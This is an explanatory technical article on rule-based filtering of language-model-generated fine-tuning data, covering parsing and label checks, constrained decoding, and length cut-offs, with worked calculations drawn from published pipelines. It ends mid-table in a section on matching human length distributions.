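# Rule-Based Filtering of Model-Generated Training Data and Its Effect on Fine-Tuning

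## How models write training data and where the checks sit

Rule-based filtering of synthetic data uses ordinary code to check training examples that a language model wrote and discard any that break a fixed rule. For instance, the code might discard examples with an empty answer, a label the task does not allow, or text that runs on for pages. Developers do this before fine-tuning, when they train an existing language model further on examples of the behaviour they want. People used to write most of those examples, but since about 2022 language models have written a growing share, and some of their output is malformed, off-task or wrong.

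### The instruction example and the training step

This data usually consists of instruction examples, each with an instruction, an optional input, and the output that the model should learn to give. A simple example has the instruction "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input [10, 92, 2, 5, -4, 92, 5, 101], and the sorted list as its output. The same task can be divided between instruction and input in different ways. As Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, "write an essay about school safety" works as an instruction with no input, but a developer could also ask for an essay on "the following topic" and give "school safety" as the input.

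In supervised fine-tuning, code joins the instruction and the input into one prompt, x, and the training process adjusts the model so that the output, y, becomes more probable after that prompt. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

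Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to y after reading x. Suppose y has two tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8. The whole output then has probability 0.4 and a loss of about 0.92. If training raises both token probabilities to 0.9, the output's probability rises to 0.81 and the loss falls to about 0.21.

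Developers often compute the loss only on the output. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of Japanese models, describes computing it over the assistant's reasoning and final answer but not the system and user messages. The loss formula doesn't depend on whether the output y is correct, so training fits the model to wrong answers in the same way as correct ones. This is the basic reason for checking the data before training.

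Developers use models to write training data mostly because it costs less. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of a generated example at $0.02, against at least $0.50 for a human-written one. Wang and colleagues paid about $600 to generate their entire dataset. The gap has not closed since then. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a preference pair (a prompt with a better and a worse response) at one to two cents for a synthetic pair and $1.30 for a human one, though they estimated the human figure from the crowdwork bill of an earlier project. Models may also write more varied tasks. Honovich and colleagues note that crowd workers tend to fall back on predictable patterns when asked to invent tasks, while a model with a suitable prompt will come up with limericks, muffin recipes that need correcting and questions about idioms.

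### Two pipelines from December 2022

Two papers from the same month set the pattern that later pipelines vary.

Wang and colleagues started from 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example. To generate new instructions, they used OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They showed the model a numbered list of eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it continue from "Task 9". They then prompted it to identify which new instructions described classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of allowed labels.

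When GPT-3 wrote the input before the answer, its inputs leaned towards one label. For example, when asked for examples of grammar error detection, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, the pipeline therefore had the model name the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each. For all other tasks, the model wrote the input and then the output. Filters removed bad or repeated items, and the remaining tasks went back into the pool used to build the next prompts. A poor instruction that passed the filters could then lead the model to write more like it.

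The run ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, so the teacher (the model that writes the data) and the student (the model that learns from it) were the same model. On a benchmark of unseen tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. The experiment tested the whole recipe, so the filters' share of the gain could be large or close to zero.

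Honovich and colleagues used only 15 seed examples, in five sets of three, all from an existing human-made collection. Their teacher was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and their student was the much smaller 11-billion-parameter T5. They prompted the teacher with three examples at a time and had it write a fourth. Every example had an instruction, an input and a field for constraints, such as "The output should be one of the following characters", followed by A to D.

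Unnatural Instructions generated each example in two passes. In the first, the model sampled instructions, inputs and constraints with a lot of randomness to get varied tasks. In the second, it wrote the output by always taking the most probable next token, to get accurate answers. Most of the filtering took place between the passes, so that the model didn't spend compute answering malformed questions. This produced a core set of 68,478 examples, which grew to 240,670 after a model rephrased the instructions.

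The automatic filters of the two pipelines were these:

| What the filter examines | Self-Instruct drops | Unnatural Instructions drops |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | instructions too similar to one already in the pool; instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", which point to things a text model cannot process; instructions that are too long or too short | examples that lack the instruction, input or constraints field |
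| Instruction and input | exact copies of an instance; instances with the same input but different outputs | copies of the examples in the prompt; examples that share both instruction and input with another |
| Output | outputs that merely repeat the input | empty outputs |

Both lists are short, and Honovich and colleagues call their own filtering minimal. Only one entry concerns whether an answer is right, and only indirectly, because if one input has two different outputs, at least one of them is suspect. The constraints field listed the answers the task allowed. The model saw it while writing the output, and the pipeline then discarded it. None of the listed filters compared the output with the constraints, so an answer of "E" to a question with options A to D could have entered the core set.

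Checks can also run earlier than in either pipeline. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) splits the writing of a maths problem and its solution into stages, runs quick rule-based tests after each, and abandons the text as soon as it fails one. The average saving is the sum, over the stages, of each stage's token count times the probability that the text was discarded before that stage. For example, a 500-token text might consist of a 50-token problem, a 150-token first half of the solution and a 300-token second half. If the rules discard 10% of texts after the problem and another 20% of the original number after the first half, the average saving is 0.10 × 150 + 0.30 × 300 = 105 tokens, or 21%. In the paper's experiments, with five models and seven reasoning benchmarks, the saving ranged from 11% to 77%.

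Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that stopping early leaves expected quality unbiased. They read this as a guarantee about the samples that survive, which looks mistaken because the theorem averages over all texts, including the abandoned ones. The surviving samples should be better than that average if the checks are useful.

### Validity, correctness and variety

In one possible example, the instruction is to label a review as positive or negative, the input is "The battery died within a week," and the output is "positive".

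A program can confirm that all three fields are present and that the output is one of the two allowed labels. The example is valid, meaning that it has the required form, but it is incorrect because the output is the wrong answer to the instruction and input. Rules mostly test form, and hand audits of both 2022 datasets found that only a little over half of the examples were fully correct after filtering.

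Variety, unlike validity and correctness, is a property of a whole set of examples. Ten thousand battery reviews could all be valid and correctly labeled but would teach a model little about restaurant reviews. Improving one of the three properties can also worsen another. For example, a rule that drops unusual-looking text may raise the share of valid examples but narrow the range of tasks.

### Filters as products, and what a pass rate means

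Almost every filter in this literature is a conjunction of tests, which means that an example must pass all of them to stay. If each test v returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the filter is their product:

$$F(x) = v_1(x) \times v_2(x) \times \dots \times v_m(x)$$

Chowdhury and colleagues write their acceptance rule as a product, so a zero on any criterion rejects the example. *CECOR* (2026), a method for building data that trains models to correct factual errors, uses the same form with five criteria. Two are plain rules requiring the corrupted claim to fall within a length range and differ from the original. The other three concern fluency, the number of reasoning steps and contradiction with the evidence, which ordinary code cannot settle on its own. A single product can therefore combine rules with a model's judgements.

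The pass rate is the share of generated examples that survives filtering. When tests are independent, meaning that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another, their pass rates multiply. Three such tests that pass 95%, 90% and 80% of examples keep 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. Even lenient tests can remove many examples together, since ten that each pass 95% keep only about 60%.

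In practice, failures tend to overlap. An output that stops mid-sentence may be too short, lack its label and fail to parse. With the same three rates, the joint pass rate could be as high as 80%, if every example that fails a milder test also fails the strictest, or as low as 65%, if no example fails more than one. To find the actual rate, a developer has to count the examples that pass all three tests.

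The order of the tests does not affect which examples remain if each test's result depends only on the example being tested. Rules against duplicates do not meet this condition, because whether they reject an example depends on what else is in the pool.

Banerjee and colleagues recently filtered model-generated data with rules that strip chatty preambles, match text lengths to those of human data and discard texts built on overused phrases. The rules kept 105,882 of 214,528 helpfulness conversations (49%) and 110,448 of 154,432 posts for a summarisation task (72%). The same phrase filter with the same thresholds removed many of the conversations but few of the posts, so a pass rate depends as much on the generator and the task as on the rule.

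The pass rate is also a weak measure of quality. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 examples are correct. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones leaves 5,400 + 2,400 = 7,800, of which 69% are correct. A filter that keeps 78% of each kind also leaves 7,800, but 60% of those are correct, the same share as before filtering.

### Why developers reach for rules

Rule-based filters are attractive mainly because they cost less than a model judge, a second model that scores or ranks the examples. For the helpfulness data of Banerjee and colleagues, generating all the conversations cost $15.56. Judging the ones that passed the rules cost $1,052.67, nearly 70 times as much, partly because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. Judging the half that the rules rejected would have added roughly $1,080 at the same average price. The rules themselves required no model calls. *LegalOne*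 (2026), which describes models for legal reasoning, cites cost as the reason for first running inexpensive filters for truncated, incomplete, duplicate or language-mixed text and sending only what is left to the judge.

Rules also give the same verdict on the same example every time, whereas about 8% of the judge's votes on the helpfulness pairs went against the majority for that pair. People can inspect rules, too. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library whose first gate checks for missing fields, token counts outside set bounds and faulty encoding. It writes every example it rejects to a file with the reason, and each run logs the pass rate at every stage. A bad rule does as much damage as a bad judge, but someone reading the log has a fair chance of finding it.

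Most of this filtering uses four kinds of rule. Structure and label checks test whether the required fields are present and whether a classification answer is one of the allowed labels. Length limits set a minimum and a maximum. Noise filters drop any example that contains an item from a list of unwanted strings or characters. Task-constraint checks use code to test whether the output meets requirements in the instruction, such as a word limit or an output format.

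Rule-based checks are still ordinary practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, lists rule-based or format checks among the typical stages of curating synthetic data, and model reports from the same year describe using them. Liu and colleagues first use a mechanical filter to remove outputs that don't properly separate reasoning from the final answer, then bring in a judge. *CAT-Translate* (2026), on small Japanese–English translation models, uses hand-written rules for errors that its developers noticed while reading the output. *ZGCM-1* (2026) kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate reasoning examples, or 58%, but gives one figure for structural checks and quality review together, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), a language model chooses the settings, such as minimum lengths and lists of refusal phrases,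 and ordinary code then applies them to every example with no further model calls.

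## Checks on structure and labels

### Parsing and required fields

The first check is whether the example parses, because code must read an example before it can test it. Most pipelines ask the teacher for a fixed layout, often JSON, a text format that stores data under named keys. A standard parser fails on a missing bracket, an unclosed quotation mark or a reply that stopped at the token limit. If parsing succeeds, the code checks that every required key is present and has a non-empty value of the right type.

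Format checks can vary in strictness. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven open models as text classifiers. Its code read everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one, so it accepted introductory text before the JSON but counted two JSON objects in one reply as an error.

The parser in *MINDLOOM* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. The pipeline breaks solved problems into steps and adds the steps back one at a time, which produces a chain of increasingly hard questions. A reply that starts a chain needs keys for a question, an answer and a list of solution steps. A reply that adds a step needs seven keys, including two lists of the knowledge that the new step requires. The parser rejects invalid JSON, missing keys and knowledge fields that are not lists of strings.

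One of their failure cases passes tests of this kind. At the third step of a chain built from an absolute-value problem, the model returned the question from step two unchanged, with both knowledge lists empty. A type check accepts an empty list as a list of strings. Shen and colleagues treat the empty fields as a warning to later stages. Two more lines of code would catch the failure immediately, one requiring the lists to have entries and one comparing the question with the previous one.

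*ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to whole conversations in which a model uses tools to answer expert science questions. The final answer must be inside answer tags, user and assistant turns must pair up, no assistant reply may be empty, and the number of tool calls must be neither too low nor too high. The paper lists these rules after a judge model's check of the final answer, an order that takes more compute than applying the rules first.

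The share of errors that a parser can catch depends heavily on the format. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, fine-tuned two very small models to turn pizza orders into structured records, using six formats for the same records. With JSON, the larger model's output failed to parse on 0.3% of 1,357 test orders and was well formed but wrong on 14.9%. Leaving refusals aside, the parser caught about one error in fifty. With a format made of ordinary words, such as "pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni", the output failed to parse on 4.6% of orders and was well formed but wrong on 4.5%, so the parser caught half the errors. A near-perfect parse rate is therefore weak evidence that the data is correct.

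Wang and colleagues also have a structural rule against pairing the same input with different outputs. The code groups examples by instruction and input, then checks each group for more than one distinct output.

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and answers each one twice, with independent errors. The two answers differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, are both right in 64% and are both wrong in 4%. A rule that drops the conflicting answers leaves a set that is 94% correct. Real errors are not independent, though, since a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again. And unless a pipeline repeats inputs on purpose, there are seldom two answers to compare.

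The rule can also do harm on open-ended tasks, because two different limericks are both good answers to "Write a limerick". In Wang and colleagues' data, 35,878 of the 82,439 instances have no input, and many of those presumably come from tasks with more than one good answer.

### Testing a label against the allowed set

For a classification task, code can go further and test whether the output is one of the allowed labels.

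A membership test depends on where the allowed set of labels comes from. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 both identify the classification tasks, 11,584 in all, and write their labels, so such a test on that data would only compare the model's output with its own list. Datasets made by people provide a more reliable list, but it can still contain errors. Cook and Song had to correct two labels in Banking77, a standard dataset of bank customers' queries. One began with a capital letter, unlike the rest, and the other ended in a stray question mark. A model that wrote the corrected version of either label would have failed an exact comparison with the original.

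Next, the code normalises the output by putting it in lower case and stripping spaces and punctuation from its ends, so that "Positive." matches "positive". Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compared the content of models' outputs with expected values and found 23 failures under exact comparison. Ten were variants such as "TechCorp Inc." with and without the full stop, and 13 were real errors.

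Normalisation can also remove characters that distinguish one label from another. Chavan's rule deletes hyphens as well, which suits company names but would turn the sentiment label "-1" into "1". A rule that strips all punctuation makes "C", "C++" and "C#" the same label. A simple safeguard is to apply the same normalisation to the allowed labels and check that they all remain distinct.

Models sometimes put the label in a bullet point, add "Answer:" in front of it or wrap it in formatting marks, so the code has to find the label inside the text. Cook and Song search for the longest labels first, because otherwise "very positive" would match "positive". But if the labels are "positive" and "negative", this search still matches "not positive" to "positive". It is safer to accept a match only when the text contains exactly one allowed label and almost nothing else.

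Fuzzy matching, which replaces the output with the most similar allowed string, is even riskier because it always returns a valid label. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) tried it on a task with 1,500 made-up product names and got 0% accuracy.

Some developers avoid the spelling problem by having the model answer with a letter that stands for the label. In Cook and Song's tests, replacing labels with such short codes lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

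### Dropping, repairing or generating again

Suppose a model labels 1,000 reviews and 450 of its outputs fall outside the allowed set. Of the other 550, 330 (60%) are correct and 220 are wrong. Dropping the 450 raises the share of correct labels from 33% to 60%, but the data still contains the same 330 correct labels and 220 wrong ones.

If 150 of the 450 rejects are label variants like "Positive." and 60% of those are also correct, repairing them brings the number of kept examples to 700, of which 420 are correct. The share of correct examples stays at 60%, but there are 90 more of them and 60 more wrong ones.

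Dropping malformed outputs can lower the share of correct answers. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters for answers in a JSON schema, meaning a fixed list of keys and types. On two-step arithmetic, 32.2% of the 600 outputs contained the right number, but only 3.3% were both right and fitted the schema. Another 29.7% fitted the schema but were wrong. A pipeline that dropped every output that didn't fit the schema would have kept 198 examples, of which about 20 (10%) were right, and thrown away some 170 right ones. Perhaps writing out their working helped the models get the right answer but also broke the format. A sample of the rejects is worth reading before deciding to drop them.

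The third option is to generate a new label for each rejected input. If every input has a 55% chance of a valid label at each attempt, replacing the 450 rejects takes about 818 further calls (450 / 0.55). The model also has to sample with some randomness, because if it always takes the most probable token, it will repeat its first answer. Generating again keeps every input in the dataset, whereas dropping loses the inputs that are hard for the model to label, and some classes may lose more than others.

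Retrying does not help when the prompt causes the error. When Xu and Bouyarmane had a model name a software tool without listing the valid names in the prompt, it never produced a valid name in up to three attempts, whether the set held 10 names or 10,000. With the names in the prompt, it produced a valid one every time. Current models rarely produce an invalid label when the prompt lists the valid ones. The error rate that Cook and Song measured fell from 0.22% for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family to 0.01% for the largest. A membership check removes almost nothing from such a model's data, because almost all the wrong labels are valid ones that the check cannot catch.

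### Constrained decoding

A developer can also prevent invalid labels instead of removing them. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks, at every step, each token that could not continue an allowed label, and rescales the probabilities of the others. If C is the set of allowed tokens after the text so far, an allowed token s gets the probability

$$P_{\text{con}}(s \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{text so far})}{\sum_{t \in C} P(t \mid \text{text so far})}$$

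Constrained decoding makes every output a valid label, but *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that its results differ from those of generating again until a valid label appears. Generating again preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two valid labels. Constrained decoding changes this ratio because it rescales the probabilities at each step by factors that differ from label to label.

Constrained decoding can turn an answer that a membership check would reject into a wrong label that passes. For example, suppose a model must label the review "Not bad at all" as "positive" or "not positive". It starts its answer with "not" 50% of the time, with "positive" 30% of the time, and with something else the rest of the time. After "not", it continues with "bad" 90% of the time and "positive" 10% of the time. Free generation then gives "positive" with probability 0.30 and "not positive" with probability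 0.05, so regenerating until the label is valid gives "positive" 0.30 / 0.35 = 86% of the time. Under constrained decoding, the first word must be "not" or "positive", so "not" has probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The only allowed continuation is then "positive", so the output is "not positive" 62.5% of the time, mostly in cases where the model would otherwise have written "not bad".

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that the method cannot lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt and output format stay the same and the right answer satisfies the constraint. The method divides that probability by the product of the allowed shares along the answer's path, and that product is at most 1. In the example above, the probability of "positive" accordingly rises from 0.30 to 0.375. The paper reports gains of up to 17.4% on reasoning tasks and attributes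 most of the losses in earlier studies to mismatched prompts and formats.

However, the proof counts every invalid output as a failure, which is right for a user who needs an answer to each question. Someone building a training set can drop the invalid outputs, so they care about the share of correct labels among the rest. In the example, that share is 86% with free generation and 37.5% with the constraint.

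Measurements show the same split. Xu and Bouyarmane ran six models on four classification benchmarks, using the same prompt with and without the constraint, and also tried letting the models reason before answering. Constrained decoding gave the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 settings. Dividing accuracy by validity gives the share of correct labels that would remain after dropping invalid outputs. These are four of the settings without prior reasoning:

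| Model and benchmark | Free: valid | Free: correct, of all | Free: correct, of valid | Constrained: correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Banking77 | 6.6% | 4.8% | 73% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B, TREC (question types) | 42.5% | 23.0% | 54% | 37.6% |
| Mistral 7B, CLINC150 (user requests) | 77.4% | 64.4% | 83% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Banking77 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 72% | 71.6% |

For each of these three models on each of the four benchmarks, the valid free outputs were right more often than the constrained ones, though sometimes only slightly. The contrast is starkest in the first row. On 1,000 bank queries, generating freely and dropping invalid outputs would yield 66 examples, 18 of them wrong, while constrained decoding would yield 1,000 examples, 752 of them wrong. The 66 valid outputs probably came from easier queries, so their 73% accuracy probably wouldn't hold for the rest.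 If the constraint left those 66 answers unchanged, about one in five of the labels it forced on the other 934 queries were right. That is far better than guessing among 77 labels, but it is poor training data.

The effect is much smaller for models that already follow the format. Across the nine larger models Cook and Song tested, mean accuracy was 0.724 without the constraint and 0.723 with it. For their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the constraint corrected 1.7% of answers on Banking77 and turned 11.6% from right to wrong. One likely cause is that the constraint forces the model to start with a label, whereas an unconstrained model can begin with an opening like "Answer:" and a parser can still find the label.

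The same trade-off is sharper for richer formats. Across all five of Ray's task types, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. But the share containing a correct answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The constraint improved accuracy for one of the three models, because its unconstrained JSON was so poor.

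Ray also had one model turn requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of entries right when only the prompt specified the format, but 48.0% when software enforced it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Every entry fitted the schema in both cases, so no structural check could distinguish the two sets. Ray advises letting the model reason freely and imposing the format only at the end.

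Constrained decoding does fix some errors. Two of Chavan's five models wrote prices as text, "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number, and the constraint eliminated this error. It did not help when the model had misunderstood the task. When asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model made only the search call, with or without the constraint. Another model made both calls under the constraint, with every required field present and filled in, and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

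Constrained decoding also hides faults in the label set. If the only allowed labels are "positive" and "negative" but many unconstrained outputs are "neutral", the developer can see from the rejects that a label is missing. Constrained decoding would force each of these outputs into one of the two allowed labels, so there would be no rejects to reveal the problem.

### Choosing the label before the input

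A pipeline can also make every label valid by choosing the label before the model writes the input, as Wang and colleagues did for classification tasks. They call this the output-first approach. In the usual order, which they call input-first, the model writes the input and then labels it.

Output-first generation produces more balanced labels. If 95% of the sentences a model writes for a grammar-checking task are grammatical, 1,000 input-first examples contain only 50 ungrammatical sentences. With the output-first order, the pipeline can request 500 of each. Even if a tenth of the requests for an ungrammatical sentence return a grammatical one, 450 ungrammatical sentences remain.

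In output-first generation, the label is the one the pipeline requested, so it may not match the text the model wrote. A request for a neutral hotel review might return "The room was fine and the staff were lovely", which most readers would call positive, but the example would still be labeled "neutral". A membership check would not catch the error, because the pipeline takes every requested label from the allowed set. To catch it, the pipeline has to have a model label the finished input without seeing the requested label, and then compare the two labels. The comparison takes one line of code, but the second label requires another model call.

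Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, generated data to train a detector of hallucinations, meaning text that departs from its source or from the facts. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write faithful text and another to write hallucinated text, using 132 to 211 examples each. The labels were frequently wrong, because texts meant to be hallucinated often contained no hallucination and some supposedly faithful texts contained one.

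The paper's filters removed texts longer than 200 tokens, limited how often one opening phrase could appear, and used a second model to score how closely each text matched its reference. Of 103,262 generated texts, 36,092 remained, and a membership check would have removed none of the other 65%. Not all of the removed texts were mislabelled, because the score limits also excluded examples that were too easy. The paper gives no separate count of wrong labels.

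Filtering also undid some of the balance between labels that came from choosing the label first. For the task of writing word definitions, it kept 12,032 of the 20,000 faithful texts generated and 5,939 of the 19,224 hallucinated ones.

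## Limits on length

A length test counts the words or tokens in a field and drops the example if the count falls outside a range. It can be applied to any output, whereas a label check works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers. The hard part is choosing the range.

### What a length test can catch

Very long outputs often come from a model that failed to stop. *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that write out their reasoning before they answer on three sets of programming problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The models hit the limit 3,298 times, and in 2,848 of those cases (86%) the output contained a run of 30 tokens that occurred at least 20 times. In these cases the model had fallen into a loop and would probably never have finished. An upper limit on length removes such outputs without having to detect the loop.

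Truncated answers are harder to catch when the generation limit is low. If the software that runs the model stops outputs at 256 tokens and the length test accepts 20 to 300, an answer cut off at the limit will pass. The software normally records whether the model ended the text itself or reached the limit, and checking that record is more reliable than counting tokens.

Some models also stop too early on their own. When Banerjee and colleagues increased one model's synthetic training data to $1,000 worth, the share of its answers that broke off before the end of the last sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, and the share of comparisons it won fell from 88% to 79%. If a teacher model has this fault, a minimum length will miss most of the incomplete answers, because an answer can lose its last few words and still be long. A test for closing punctuation would catch more of them, but it would also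 drop good examples, because people often leave the final full stop off a short summary.

An upper limit on length catches added chatter only when the chatter and the answer together exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 18 words and the model often begins with "Sure, I'd be happy to help! Here is your answer:", which is ten words. A 12-word answer with this opening has 22 words and fails, but a 6-word answer with the same opening has 16 and passes.

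### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest length filter is a minimum and maximum chosen by the developer. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with 500 maths problems, have a model write more, and train it on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its answers instead of giving it examples to copy. They drop any new problem with fewer than 3 words or more than 150. In their experience, longer problems often repeat themselves or include the solution, and shorter ones usually lack the information needed to solve them.

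The effect of even a limit this loose depends on how the code counts words. If it splits the text at spaces, "Factor x^2 - 5x + 6" has six words and passes, while the same problem written as "Factor x^2-5x+6" has two and fails.

The human-written problems that supplied the seeds have a mean length of 75 tokens with a standard deviation of 93, so some must be very long. The problems that the model wrote and the filters kept have a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of only 27. The filter may have caused part of this narrowing, though the model may also have written problems of more uniform length.

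Fixed length limits are easy to read in a log and to debate, but each suits only one field of one task. A 150-word cap suits a maths question, but the reasoning that answers it may run to thousands of tokens. A developer with fifty tasks needs either a separate minimum and maximum for each or a rule that calculates them from data.

### Limits from a few demonstrations

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-GUIDE*, derive the limits from the examples that define the task. Their method takes one instruction and up to three worked examples, has a 7-billion-parameter model write many more, and fine-tunes the same model on the result. The code computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the lengths in the worked examples, separately for inputs and outputs, and keeps a generated text only if

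$$\mu - 2\sigma < \text{length} < \mu + 2\sigma$$

The justification is that about 95% of values in a normal distribution (the bell curve) lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

Suppose the three example outputs have 8, 10 and 15 words. Their mean is 11. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 26. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of examples, gives 13, and the square root of 13 gives a standard deviation of 3.6. Two standard deviations on either side of the mean gives a range of 3.8 to 18.2, so the filter keeps outputs of 4 to 18 words. Code that divides by 3 instead, as the Python library NumPy does by default, gets a standard deviation of 2.9 and keeps only outputs of 6 to 16 words.

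If all three outputs have the same length, σ is zero and the range is empty, since no number is both greater and less than 11. When length is counted in words, this happens in any classification task whose labels are all single words, and the filter rejects everything, including exact copies of the demonstrations. Counting characters helps if the labels differ in length, but not if all three demonstrations have the same label. Any implementation therefore needs a minimum width for the range.

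Three values also give a very imprecise estimate of spread. For the lengths 8, 10 and 15, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, assuming normal lengths, runs from 1.9 to 22.7 words. Replacing the 15-word example with an 11-word one narrows the accepted range to 6.6–12.7 words, so the filter would drop the original 15-word example.

Even if lengths are normally distributed and the demonstrations are a random sample, uncertainty in the estimated mean and standard deviation makes the filter discard more good examples than intended. A range of two estimated standard deviations on either side of the estimated mean keeps about 77% of good examples on average, rather than 95%. Keeping 95% would require about five estimated standard deviations on either side. The filter tests both input and output lengths, so if the two were independent, the two-standard-deviation range would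 keep only about 60% of good examples (0.77 × 0.77).

Lengths are seldom normally distributed, because they cannot fall below zero and usually have a long tail of large values. For the human-written maths problems above, with a mean of 75 tokens and a standard deviation of 93, the rule gives a range of −111 to 261 tokens, so the lower limit excludes nothing. One remedy is to apply the rule to the logarithms of the lengths, which keeps the lower limit above zero. For lengths of 8, 10 and 15 words, this gives a range of 5.6 to 20.1 words.

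Still, taking the limits from the demonstrations has advantages. Nobody has to choose a number for each task, and an abnormally long output in the generated data cannot loosen the limits.

### Limits from the median of the generated data

A pipeline without demonstrations has to set its limits from the generated data, runaway outputs included. Huang and colleagues do this with medians. Their aim is to teach a model to reason more briefly. The model answers each training question three times, and the code keeps the shortest answer that is correct and free of loops. It then drops every remaining example whose reasoning is longer than

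$$\tilde{\lambda} + \alpha \times \text{median}\left(|\lambda_i - \tilde{\lambda}|\right)$$

Here λ_i is the length of the reasoning in example i, λ̃ is the median of those lengths, and α sets the strictness. The second median is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the lengths from λ̃. There is no lower limit on length.

The median of five lengths of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 5,000 tokens is 120. The distances from the median are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 4,880, and their median is 10. With α = 1, the cut-off is 130, so the rule drops the 5,000-token example and keeps the other four. If the outlier had 50,000 tokens, the cut-off would still be 130.

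A two-standard-deviation rule on the same data keeps the outlier. The mean is 1,092 and the standard deviation is 2,185, so the upper limit is 5,461. The outlier raises this limit by inflating the standard deviation. No value in a set of five can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean, so the rule could never drop a value from a set that small.

The setting α = 1, which Huang and colleagues use by default, removes many examples that aren't outliers. By definition, half of all examples lie within one MAD of the median. If the lengths are symmetric, the other half splits evenly between the two sides, so the rule drops the longest quarter of the data. With a long right tail it drops more, about 31% for an exponential distribution. That suits a project that aims for shorter reasoning. A developer who only wants to remove extremely long examples would need an α of about 3,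 which drops around 2% of normally distributed lengths.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models at several settings without the best-of-three selection and tested them on 1,883 maths problems that the model has to solve by writing a program:

| α | Share dropped if lengths were normal | Problems solved | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no length filter | 0% | 73.5% | 1,191 |
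| 2 | 9% | 74.4% | 1,071 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 74.2% | 918 |
| 1 | 25% | 73.5% | 878 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 72.8% | 836 |

The filter clearly shortened the reasoning, by 26% at α = 1, and barely changed accuracy. With 1,883 problems, the standard error of each score is about one percentage point, so the differences in the accuracy column could be chance. Small differences are also unreliable here because this experiment gives 73.5% for plain fine-tuning and 74.5% for fine-tuning on the best of three answers, while the paper's main comparison gives almost the same two results with the labels swapped.

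The model solved 63.7% before fine-tuning, so nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning on its own answers, with or without a length limit. On three other models, the full method solved 0 to 1.7 points more than plain fine-tuning and shortened the output by 8% to 49%, though the reduction in length includes the effect of choosing the shortest answer.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the length filter may remove hard problems that need long reasoning, but they argue that it removes pieces of reasoning, not problems. In the procedure they describe, however, only one answer per question remains when the filter runs, so removing an answer also removes its question. The risk is greater when a dataset mixes tasks. Before fine-tuning, their model wrote an average of 472 tokens when judging whether code matched a search query and 10,953 on a set of harder programming problems. A single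 cut-off for both would probably delete most of the programming problems, so it makes sense that they trained on each dataset separately.

### Matching the lengths of human text

Banerjee and colleagues use human data as the standard. They compute a histogram of token lengths in a human-made dataset, meaning the share of texts in each length band, and filter the generated texts to match it. They do not spell out the sampling rule, but the usual way is to keep texts from each band with a probability proportional to the human share divided by the generated share. If h_b and g_b are those shares for band b, the probability of keeping a text is

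$$k_b = \frac{h_b / g_b}{\max_c \left( h_c / g_c \right)}$$

For example, the generated texts might be longer than the human ones:

| Length in tokens | Human share | Generated share | Ratio | Probability of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 100 to 300 | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 32% |
| over 300 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 13% |

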